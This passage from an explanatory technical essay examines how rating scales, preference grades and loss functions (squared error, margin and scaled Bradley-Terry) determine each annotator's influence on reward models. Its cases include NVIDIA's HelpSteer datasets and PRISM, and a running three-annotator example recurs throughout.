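The score determines the strength of a pair, but the one answer the researchers drew determines its direction. If three people clearly prefer B and the draw picks the fourth, who prefers A, training treats the pair as a strong preference for A. The researchers also tried ranking such dissenting answers low, which did slightly better on held-out MultiPref pairs and slightly worse on RewardBench 2.

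They also tested soft labels on human data, using the same agreement scores as the labels. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points (p = 0.314). Using the annotators' average opinion as the target, which includes which response the majority preferred, lowered the score by 0.4 points (p = 0.694). Liu and colleagues' much larger gains came from simulated labels that satisfied their assumption exactly, and four real annotators give only a rough estimate of a population's preferences.

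## HelpSteer: five-point ratings on several attributes

A rating describes one response on its own, unlike a strength label, which describes the gap between two. Ana, Ben and Chris now each rate both responses, and the developer subtracts one rating from the other to get each person's preference. The chip company NVIDIA, which also trains language models, collected two public datasets of such ratings, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2.

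### What the annotators rated

In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 US annotators rate 37,120 responses on five attributes. Three measure how good a response is: helpfulness (the overall verdict), correctness (accuracy and completeness) and coherence (clarity and consistency). The other two only describe the response: complexity (how advanced the language is) and verbosity (how wordy it is for what the prompt asked).

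Annotators rated each attribute on a Likert scale from 0 to 4, with a written definition for every number. For helpfulness, 4 means extremely helpful, 3 mostly helpful with some room for improvement, 2 partially helpful but missing the overall goal, 1 borderline unhelpful but still usable in a small way, and 0 useless. Annotators also saw worked examples, such as a prompt asking for a two-sentence summary, where a response that only copied the first sentence of the text got 0 for helpfulness and a proper summary got 4.

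These definitions are meant to give annotators a common unit, but they can't guarantee that the steps between ratings are equal. The training method nonetheless treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

HelpSteer used ratings partly to reduce annotation costs. Four responses to a prompt need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons, and the difference grows with the number of responses.

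The second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), involved about 1,000 annotators and two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated each response, compared with one in HelpSteer, and each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The reward model has five outputs, one per attribute, and training minimizes the squared error between each output and the corresponding rating.

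### The pull of a rating

If an annotator rates a response y and the model predicts s, the loss term is (s − y)² and its derivative with respect to s is 2(s − y), so a rating further from the prediction has a larger effect on the gradient.

To compare this with the earlier formats, we need the pull on d, the reward difference. Consider one attribute, and suppose an annotator rates A as a and B as b. With m as the average of the two predicted scores, the annotator's two loss terms add up to

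2(m − (a + b)/2)² + ½(d − (b − a))².

Only the second part depends on d. Its derivative is d − (b − a), so the pull is

|d − (b − a)|,

the distance between the model's gap and the annotator's own gap. Like a soft label, a rating sets a specific gap as its goal.

Only the ends of the scale limit this pull. It can be as large as 4 when the rewards are equal, and can approach 8 when the model strongly favors the other response. A vote's pull under the Bradley-Terry loss never exceeds 1. The two losses use different units, so only the ratios within each loss are directly comparable. At equal rewards, a four-point gap has four times the pull of a one-point gap. With Llama 2's large margins, "significantly better" had only 1.3 times the pull of "slightly better".

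The pulls balance when d equals the average gap:

d = (1/n) · Σ (b_i − a_i),

where n is the number of annotators. If one person's gap grows by a point, d moves by 1/n, whether the gap was small or large before. Unlike the pull of a vote, the pull of a rating never levels off.

Averaging the ratings before training makes no difference here, because the total squared error for a response equals n(s − ȳ)² plus a constant, where ȳ is the mean rating. Each person has the same influence on the fitted score either way.

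### The running example with ratings

Suppose the three annotators rate helpfulness as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Chris | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Gap (B minus A) | 1 | 1 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Pull at equal rewards | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Pull at the fitted d | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | |
| Gap after stretching each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |

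A leads by 0.67 because Chris's gap is twice as large as Ana's and Ben's combined. If Chris had given A a 3 and B a 1, d would be 0. If Chris's gap had been one point, B would lead by 0.33. Under Llama 2's margin loss, however, no strength label from Chris could put A ahead.

The result depends on the loss as well as the ratings. If training minimized absolute error instead of squared error, each rating would contribute a gradient of the same size, however far it was from the prediction. The fitted scores would then be the medians, 2 for A and 3 for B, so B would lead by 1.

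The last row of the table shows a common correction for differences in scale use, which subtracts each person's lowest rating and divides by the difference between their highest and lowest. B then leads by 0.33. With only two ratings per person, this correction turns every gap, however small, into a gap of 1, so each person counts equally. In a real dataset, the corrected gaps would also depend on how Ana and Ben rated other responses. If their ratings elsewhere spanned two points, their gaps would shrink to 0.5 each and A and B would tie. If they used the whole scale elsewhere, A would win again.

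Whether stretching is an improvement depends on why Ana and Ben stayed between 2 and 3. If they saw little difference between the responses, the original ratings were accurate and stretching exaggerates the difference. If they avoid the ends of any scale, stretching corrects for that habit. The ratings of this pair fit both explanations.

NVIDIA also reduced the ratings to plain choices when it trained a language model with DPO. It counted the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner and dropped pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. In the example, Chris's large gap would make A the winner, but training would then treat that win the same as any other, regardless of the gap's size.

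### Generous raters and wide-ranging raters

People can differ in their use of a scale in two ways. One person may give higher ratings across the board, and another may spread their ratings further apart. As a simple model, let annotator i's rating be

c_i + k_i · q,

where q is how good that person finds the response, c_i is a personal offset and k_i is a personal spread. The gap between the two ratings is then k_i(q_B − q_A). The offset cancels, so a harsh annotator who takes a point off everything has the same effect on d as a neutral one. The spread does not cancel. Someone with four times the spread has four times the influence at equal rewards, on every pair they rate.

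An annotator's constant tendency to rate high or low cancels out only if the same person rates both responses. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so if a neutral person rated A and someone one point harsher rated B, A would gain a one-point lead from that alone. HelpSteer2 fixed this by having each annotator rate both responses. The problem can return during data cleaning if the remaining ratings for A and B come from different people.

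Annotators who rate consistently high or low can also lose influence at the ends of the scale. A generous annotator who gives response A a 4, the maximum, can't give B a higher score, so a preference for B goes unrecorded. This matters more as language models improve. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to rate one response as clearer than another.

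Offsets matter again when a developer compares responses to different prompts. Wang and colleagues consider such comparisons an advantage of regression. Bradley-Terry training leaves a free constant for each prompt, so a response with a reward of 4 isn't necessarily better than a response to another prompt with a reward of 2. With regression, the response with the higher predicted rating should be better even if the prompts differ. But this requires annotators to share a zero point as well as a unit. If a harsh group rated most of the legal answers, the model could learn to predict lower ratings for them.

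A developer could try to estimate each person's offset and spread, but this is hard with HelpSteer2 because it had about 1,000 annotators, and two people rarely rated the same set of responses. A person with a wide spread may have strong opinions, or may have received pairs of very unequal quality.

### From five attributes to one reward

The HelpSteer2 reward models predict five attribute scores, but most later training requires a single score. NVIDIA combines the five by multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. In its model cards, NVIDIA recommends different coefficients for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, a smaller model trained on the same data.

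| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 | Coefficient, 340B model | Coefficient, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | −0.33 | −0.40 |

In the larger model, helpfulness, which is the annotators' overall verdict, has the smallest of the five coefficients in absolute value. An annotator who finds a response unhelpful because of its tone, and takes one point off helpfulness only, lowers its reward by 0.30 divided by the number of annotators. An annotator who thinks the response contains an error will probably take one point off both helpfulness and correctness, which lowers the reward by 1.04 divided by the number of annotators.

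Because the attributes overlap heavily, one judgment can count several times. We can estimate the overlap from the reported correlations and standard deviations. A response that scores one point higher than another for helpfulness also tends to score 0.94 higher for correctness and 0.25 higher for coherence, with small differences in the other two attributes. Its combined reward is then about 1.15 higher in the 340B model, and only 0.30 of that comes from the helpfulness rating itself. In the 70B model, the combined reward is about 1.56 higher.

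This can determine the outcome of the running example. The helpfulness ratings are the same in every row below, but the annotators may repeat the gap in their correctness ratings.

| Who repeats their gap under correctness | d, 340B coefficients | d, 70B coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Ana and Ben only | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| All three | −0.69 | −0.97 |

If Chris dislikes B's style while Ana and Ben think A leaves something out, B wins, even though the gap between Chris's helpfulness ratings is still four times as large as theirs. The developer may want this, since errors matter more than style in many uses. But it also gives an annotator who thinks of any disappointing response as "incomplete" more influence than one who judges each attribute separately.

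Complexity and verbosity work differently, because annotators can only use them to describe a response, not to say whether they like it. The developer sets that preference through the coefficients, which are the same for every reader and every prompt. An annotator who finds jargon annoying still raises a response's reward by honestly rating it 4 for complexity, since that coefficient is positive. Someone who enjoys long answers lowers a response's reward by honestly rating it as verbose.

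NVIDIA chose its coefficients by searching for the values that scored best on RewardBench. The benchmark's labels, rather than the annotators, therefore determine how much each attribute counts. The models' RewardBench scores of 92.0 and 88.8 depend partly on those coefficients, so they aren't a fully independent test. I doubt the search inflated them much, since it adjusted only five numbers and the benchmark has 2,985 comparisons. But RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses overall, so it can't show whether the balance between correctness and brevity suits a particular group of users.

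The developer can also change the coefficients for different purposes. When Wang and colleagues used the 70B reward model to train chat models with DPO and PPO, they kept its coefficients for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but left out complexity and verbosity.

The original HelpSteer project avoided part of this choice with SteerLM, which trains the language model on responses labeled with their attribute ratings. People can then request, for example, a response with high correctness and low complexity. A teacher could ask for simple language and an engineer for advanced language. But somebody still has to pick the default. NVIDIA first requested a 4 for both complexity and verbosity, then found that 2 worked better with HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long as those in the original HelpSteer.

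### Cleaning by agreement

HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed a lot at first, and Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before training. They had found in early explorations that noisy ratings could confuse the model about what deserves a high score. The cleaning had several steps:

- Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it.
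- Only the three annotations most in agreement stayed in the data.
- The annotation vendor, Scale AI, reviewed the ratings and removed those of annotators whom it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others.
- Finally, NVIDIA dropped a pair if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

In total, about half of all annotations never reached the final dataset.

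The running example would trigger this process, because B's ratings of 3, 3 and 0 span 3 points. Suppose each of the two additional annotators gives the same ratings as either Ana or Chris.

| The two additional annotators | d, mean of all five | d, after keeping the three most in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both rate like Ana | 0 | 1 |
| One rates like Ana, one like Chris | −1 | 1 |
| Both rate like Chris | −2 | −4 |

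In the first row, Chris is the only extreme rater, and the cleaning removes his answer, which would have canceled out the other four. This protects against a rater who is careless, confused or exaggerating. In the second row, two of the five raters strongly prefer A. The mean favors A, but the cleaning discards both of their ratings and B wins by a full point. In the third row, the cleaning discards Ana's and Ben's ratings instead. When one person changes sides, the mean changes by one point, but the cleaned result can change from 1 to −4.

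The procedure therefore decides by majority whose ratings count before it takes strength into account. It can't distinguish a careless outlier from a sincere minority, or from an annotator who notices a factual error that everyone else missed, because all of their ratings are far from the others.

Extreme ratings alone don't remove an annotator's weight, however. If Ana and Ben had given both responses a 2, Chris's 4 and 0 would each have been within 2 points of theirs. All three would have stayed in the data, and A would have led by 1.33. In the original example, Chris would also have stayed in by giving B a 1 instead of a 0. That would have avoided the extra annotators and left A ahead by 0.33.

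Removing annotators who consistently disagree goes further, because it also deletes their judgments on pairs where they agreed. An annotator with unusual tastes, such as a strong dislike of long answers, could lose all influence on the reward model this way.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may disagree because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" rather than a misunderstanding of the task. They chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

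| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and the vendor's cleaning | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Part of this increase reflects better annotation. NVIDIA clarified, for example, how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. But deleting disagreements raises measured agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. If three people pick ratings from 0 to 4 at random, their kappa is 0, but it is 0.50 among the 52% of responses on which their ratings lie within 2 points of each other. NVIDIA's final filter removed far less data, so it had a smaller effect. The filter used only the helpfulness ratings. Consistent with that, agreement rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness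 and correctness, which are closely related, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 after training on HelpSteer. We can't attribute the improvement to the cleaning, because HelpSteer2 also had more annotators per response, paired ratings, different prompts and better responses. RewardBench has one correct answer per comparison, so a model would be unlikely to score lower for ignoring a minority's tastes.

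### How people use such grades

Each annotator's weight depends on how people spread their ratings, which varies with the task. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated the effort, evidence and grounding behind questions that peer reviewers or language models had asked about research papers, at first on a scale from 1 to 5. After a quarter of the annotations, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the team switched to a scale of 0 or 1. The researchers did the rating themselves, so crowdworkers might behave differently.

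If all annotators use only the two ends of a five-point scale, it works much like a pass-or-fail judgment, and nobody gains influence from a wide spread. Influence becomes unequal when some annotators use only the ends and others stay near the middle. HelpSteer2's final helpfulness scores were less polarized than those in the pilot. They had a mean of 2.87 and a standard deviation of 1.27, whereas scores of only 0 and 4 with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 1.80. These figures describe the cleaned dataset as a whole, so they don't measure how much individual annotators differed.

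A higher number should also mean that the rater sees a larger difference. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this with two existing datasets in which people rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images or the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. They checked whether each step up a group's scale made an item more likely to be harmful according to a reference judgment, and whether the group's scores separated harmful items from harmless ones.

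A group could do well on the second test and poorly on the first. Judged against experts who followed written guidelines, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters separated the harmful images from the harmless ones about as well as other groups did, but their finer distinctions matched the experts' judgments least. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Squared-error training would still treat each of those steps as a full point.

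Groups of Black raters did worst on both tests when Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd, but not when they compared each group with the experts. The researchers suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalized groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines covered them. Cleaning the data by agreement with other annotators would tend to remove ratings that flag such harms.

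They therefore warn against using their measures to exclude groups. When a group's ratings differ from the crowd's, they recommend examining those items and, if the ratings reflect a real difference in perception, including them with suitable weights when training the reward model.

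## HelpSteer2-Preference: two formats on the same responses

Meta's strength labels and NVIDIA's ratings came from different people judging different responses, so comparing the resulting reward models couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the data. But NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators had judged the same responses in both formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released the annotators' preference grades alongside the ratings and trained reward models on each.

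### Six grades and no tie

After rating both responses, each annotator compared them using one of six grades. The grades −3, −2 and −1 mean that Response 1 is "much better", "better" or "slightly better", and 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for Response 2. The scale has no 0 because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Annotators could also answer "neither response is valid" if both were so bad that choosing between them was pointless, and NVIDIA excluded those answers.

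NVIDIA's guidelines link each grade to a kind of difference. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal preference, when both responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" is for a correct answer against an incorrect one, or for major differences in readability. The grades therefore mean the same thing for every annotator, but they don't measure how much each annotator cares. If Chris can't stand B's chatty tone, that counts as personal taste, so he can give A only the weakest grade unless B also has something like a factual error.

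In the running example, suppose he has found one. With A as Response 1, Ana and Ben each answer 1 and Chris answers −3.

### How closely the formats agree

The preference grades correlate at 0.90 with the differences between helpfulness ratings. The rating gap was 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of strong preferences and 1 point for 58.0% of slight preferences. Measured in rating points, "much better" is therefore roughly three times as large as "slightly better", though rating points may not be equal steps either.

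We should expect a high correlation here because the same people gave both answers in one sitting, and both numbers are averages of the answers that agreed most. Two separate groups of annotators, each using a different format, might agree less.

Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons can detect differences too small for a five-point rating scale. That is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But the guidelines also told annotators to choose the shorter response in a tie. Three annotators who see no difference and follow this rule will all pick the same response, which looks like a consistent preference.

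The two formats can still produce different language models. Wang and colleagues trained one model with DPO on the preference grades and another on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges the responses, the first scored 40.4 and the second 32.6. The starting model scored 38.1, so training on the converted ratings lowered its score.

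### Which answers remain after cleaning

Three to five people judged each pair. As with the ratings, NVIDIA kept the three most similar answers and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of pairs. It then averaged the three answers into a single grade, rounded it to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose grade was 0. This left 7,118 pairs.

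| Answers (positive favors B) | Three most similar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −3 | 1, 1, −3 | Dropped: they span 4 points |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | Dropped: the average rounds to 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −3 | 1, 1, 1 | Kept as 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −3, −3 | 1, 1, 1 | Kept as 1 |
| 1, 1, −3, −3, −3 | −3, −3, −3 | Kept as −3 |

In the original example, Chris's dissent removes the whole pair. If two more annotators side with Ana and Ben, the pair stays in the data with a grade of 1 for B, and Chris's answer is discarded. One dissenter among three annotators can therefore remove a pair, but a dissenter has no influence when three others give the same answer.

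Together, these rules ensure that the answers NVIDIA kept for each pair in the training data all favor the same response. Votes for different responses are at least 2 points apart, and exactly 2 points apart only if every vote is "slightly better". Three such votes that don't all agree average to ⅓ or −⅓, which rounds to 0. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, although no annotator changed an answer.

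The rounding also brings back the ties that NVIDIA tried to avoid. But these ties mean that annotators disagreed, not that any of them thought the responses were equally good.

A reward model can still favor one response in a pair that was dropped from its training data, because it scores both responses using what it learned from other pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those that NVIDIA had removed, for *Diverging Preferences*, the analysis of disagreement that Xu and colleagues cited. Annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of pairs. When a regression model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two responses, the average gap between their rewards was 1.57 if annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 if they diverged. The gap was 1.34 if annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The model therefore scored the responses in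 contested pairs almost as far apart as those in uncontested pairs.

### A grade as a number of votes

Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models in three ways. The regular loss ignores the strength of a grade. The margin loss subtracts a margin m of 1, 2 or 3 from the reward gap, as Llama 2's did. The third, which they introduced as Scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the loss by m instead:

loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

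If g is the lead of the chosen response, differentiating gives a pull of

m · σ(−g),

which is always m times the pull of an ordinary vote. When m is a whole number, this loss is the sum of m identical Bradley-Terry terms, so a grade of 3 counts exactly as much as three votes. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the method as sampling strong preferences repeatedly. If M_B is the sum of the grades for B and M_A is the sum for A, ignoring signs, the pulls balance at

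d = ln(M_B / M_A).

Suppose NVIDIA had trained on the three answers without cleaning them. Ana and Ben would have two votes between them and Chris would have three, so

d = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41,

and A would win. At that point Ana and Ben each have a pull of 0.6, and Chris has a pull of 1.2.

| Chris's grade for A | d, regular loss | d, margin loss | d, scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
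| Better | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Much better | 0.69 | 1.03 | −0.41 |

A margin can't raise Chris's pull above 1. Under the scaled loss, however, that pull is 1.5 when the two responses have equal rewards, and it is limited only by the highest grade on the scale.

When the model disagrees with the annotator, the margin loss adds little to a strong grade's influence on training, whereas the scaled loss still triples it.

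Whether Chris wins depends on the numbers the developer assigns to the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues complain that such losses give no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should contribute two or three times the gradient of a weak one. In this example, doubling the gradient produces a tie, and tripling it makes A win. The multipliers of 1, 3 and 10 used for INF-ORM would put A ahead by 1.61.

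In NVIDIA's actual training, m is the grade that remains after cleaning, so the scaled loss never weighs Chris's grade against Ana's and Ben's on the same pair. It gives more influence to pairs on which the remaining annotators agreed on a strong preference, so a strong grade gains weight only if other annotators gave similar ones.

Wang and colleagues prefer scaling to margins partly because the margin loss stays high even when the model is right. If the chosen response leads by 1 in reward and the preference has the strongest grade, the loss is 2.13 with a margin and 0.94 with scaling. They worry that the higher loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. This argument is weak because training follows the slope of the loss, not its height. The slopes are similar in size (0.88 with a margin and 0.81 with scaling), and both losses push the model to increase the lead.

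Their other reason is that annotators probably make fewer mistakes when they give strong grades, so emphasizing those grades should make training more robust to errors. This reason is more convincing, although a mistaken "much better" does three times as much damage as a mistaken "slightly better".

### What the benchmark scores show

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The helpfulness regression model predicts only the helpfulness rating, so Wang and colleagues didn't have to choose coefficients for several attributes. They also used this model as a starting point for Bradley-Terry training.

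| Training method | RewardBench score | Score when starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness regression | 93.0 | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotators' answers, because the best models for the two formats scored similarly, at 92.7 and 93.0. Combining the formats in two stages, with the preference grades used in the second, did slightly better. When they replaced those grades with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the grades seem to add information that the ratings lack.

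These differences are small compared with the sampling error, which is around half a point for each score. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench itself to choose training checkpoints and learning rates, which tends to inflate the results. When they trained language models with the DPO versions of the three losses, the scores on Arena Hard, another automated benchmark, were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

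Later results also cast doubt on whether scaling is generally better. In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, scaling beat margins in five of six comparisons on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark.

The scaled model also did worst in the label-prediction test, with an average error of 2.7 steps. This makes sense because the multiplier doesn't set a target for the reward gap. If all the answers on a pair favor B, training pushes the gap up without limit whether the grade is 1 or 3, and the grade affects only how strongly.

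We can't tell from these scores whether one "much better" vote should outweigh two "slightly better" votes for the other response. The cleaned training data contain no pairs on which the remaining annotators disagree, and RewardBench marks one response as correct in every comparison. A model that would rank the responses as Chris does could get the same score as one that would rank them as Ana and Ben do. The scores are some evidence that emphasizing clear, agreed preferences may help a model recognize clearly better responses.

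Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of disagreement when they undid part of the cleaning. Keeping the pairs on which annotators' answers varied widely lowered the best score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all of a pair's answers instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. They conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset is better, but a model would lose points on RewardBench for learning minority tastes as well as for learning annotators' mistakes.

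### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA used the same six grades in 2025 for a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged its 40,476 pairs of responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. NVIDIA combined and filtered the grades as before and adopted the scaled loss, citing the 2024 results.

NVIDIA changed how it treated the answer "neither response is valid". It removed a pair if a single annotator gave this answer, even when all the others agreed with each other.

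The new guidelines also tied the grades to the ratings. "Slightly better" should go with a helpfulness gap of 0 to 1 points, "better" with 1 to 2, and "much better" with at least 2. A strong correlation between the two formats would partly show that annotators had followed instructions, so the data are less useful for comparing the formats.

Two vendors supplied the annotators, and the grades differed between them. Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, scientific and coding prompts, most often gave grades near 2 in either direction. Translated's annotators, who judged the multilingual prompts, more often gave slight preferences. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Under the scaled loss, a pair with a grade of 2 contributes twice as much to the loss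 as a pair with a grade of 1 at the same reward gap. If vendor training explains the difference in grades, that training also determines how much weight each vendor's annotators get.

NVIDIA got its best results by training separate models on the two groups' data. The English model, trained on the general, scientific and coding prompts, scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify correct answers. The multilingual model scored 82.4 and 69.4. A model trained on all the data scored lower than both, at 78.5 and 68.9.

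Response length also affected the two models differently. When NVIDIA compared a short correct response with a short incorrect one, both models scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual model.

Preferred responses were 8.7% longer than rejected ones in the general-prompt data and 3.6% longer in the multilingual data. This difference became much larger when NVIDIA used the reward models to train a chatbot. After training with the English reward model, the chatbot's average response on one benchmark grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900. With the multilingual reward model, the length hardly changed. A mild preference in one group's answers can therefore have a large effect on a chatbot, even if the reward models' benchmark scores are fairly close.

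### Reusing the grades in 2026

Whether strong grades should get extra weight depends partly on whether they are more reliable. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3 by holding out one annotator's answer and comparing it with the others when those agreed on a winner. The held-out annotator picked the same winner 96% of the time when the others' average grade was at most 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

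However, NVIDIA's cleaning guarantees the 100%. The vote counts in the test imply that the dataset contains exactly three votes for each pair tested, all within 2 points of each other. If two of them favor B with an average grade above 1.5, at least one of those two is a 2 or a 3. A vote for A would be at least 3 points away from that grade, so the cleaning would have removed either the vote for A or the whole pair.

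*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, provides better evidence. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% of those they had graded "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that strong grades are more reliable. That would justify giving them more weight even if one thinks stronger feelings shouldn't count for more, though the study doesn't show that the right multiplier is 3.

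Khorasani and colleagues also propose a DPO loss that subtracts a margin for the grade from the reward gap, then divides the result by a noise scale learned for each prompt. The scale can range from 0.5 to 2, and an answer's maximum pull is 1 divided by the scale, so the maximum is four times as large for the least noisy prompts as for the noisiest. In a test on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a language model trained this way beat one trained with a constant scale 58% of the time, as scored by a separate reward model. All annotators of a prompt share the same scale, so it can't correct for differences in how Chris and Ana use the grades.

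*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead converts individual answers in both NVIDIA datasets into vote shares, counting a tie as half a vote for each response. In the running example, B's share would be two thirds. Bradley-Terry training with that share as the target would give d = ln 2, the same as a forced choice. Chris's vote would count again, but a strong preference would count no more than a slight one. In HelpSteer3, this method can recover only the mildest disagreements, because NVIDIA removed the others before releasing the data.

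## Ratings from 0 to 100 and amounts of money

HelpSteer's annotators could put at most four points between two responses. With a slider from 0 to 100, or an amount of money, one person can report a gap 20 or 100 times as large as another's. These formats let people separate mild preferences from strong ones much more precisely, but they also give anyone who habitually uses big numbers more influence over the reward model.

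### A slider with hidden numbers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects, and saw up to four responses from different models. They rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which wrote two responses per turn for the participant to rate. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings and records who gave each one.

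NVIDIA's guidelines defined every rating in words, but Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of a good response because they wanted to capture differences in people's standards. Participants shared only the two words at the ends of the slider. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people, but they chose ratings because they show how strong a preference is, and because a developer can turn ratings into rankings but not the other way around.

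"The PRISM Alignment Dataset" uses its ratings in different ways. To rank the 21 models, it counts how often each one beat another, with a 5-point threshold for ties, so a win by 10 points counts as much as a win by 90. To estimate how well a model would serve a whole population, it uses both the model's average rating and the share of people who would rate it highest.

A fine scale can pick up small differences. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants to compare four models. One was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and another was also adapted to the individual participant. Participants rated the adapted model 1.46 points higher on average than the pooled one (p = 0.035), but their rankings of the same conversations showed no clear difference.

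### How spread becomes weight

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chris rate the running example's two responses from 0 to 100.

| | Ana | Ben | Chris | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 60 | 70 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Response B | 65 | 75 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Gap (B minus A) | 5 | 5 | −100 | −30 |
| Gap divided by its own size | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |

Under the squared-error loss that NVIDIA used for HelpSteer, the pull is the distance between d and the annotator's own gap. At equal rewards, Ana and Ben each have a pull of 5 and Chris has a pull of 100, so it would take 20 people like Ana to balance Chris, compared with four on the five-point scale. Chris used the whole scale both times, but Ana can report a gap of 5 points on the slider, whereas the smallest gap she could report on the five-point scale was one step, which corresponds to 25 points.

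Coarse scales can also make equal gaps unequal. If a developer rounded these ratings to the nearest multiple of 25, Ana's 60 and 65 would become 50 and 75, while Ben's 70 and 75 would both become 75. Ana's 5-point preference would grow to 25 points, and Ben's would disappear.

Dividing each gap by its own size, as in the last row, turns the ratings into plain votes, just as stretching did on the five-point scale, and B wins by 1/3. A less drastic correction divides each gap by the typical size of that person's gaps, so that a preference counts as strong if it is strong for that person. The winner then depends on how the three people rated other pairs:

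| Typical gap for Ana and Ben | Typical gap for Chris | Corrected gaps | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.5, 0.5, −2 | −0.33 |

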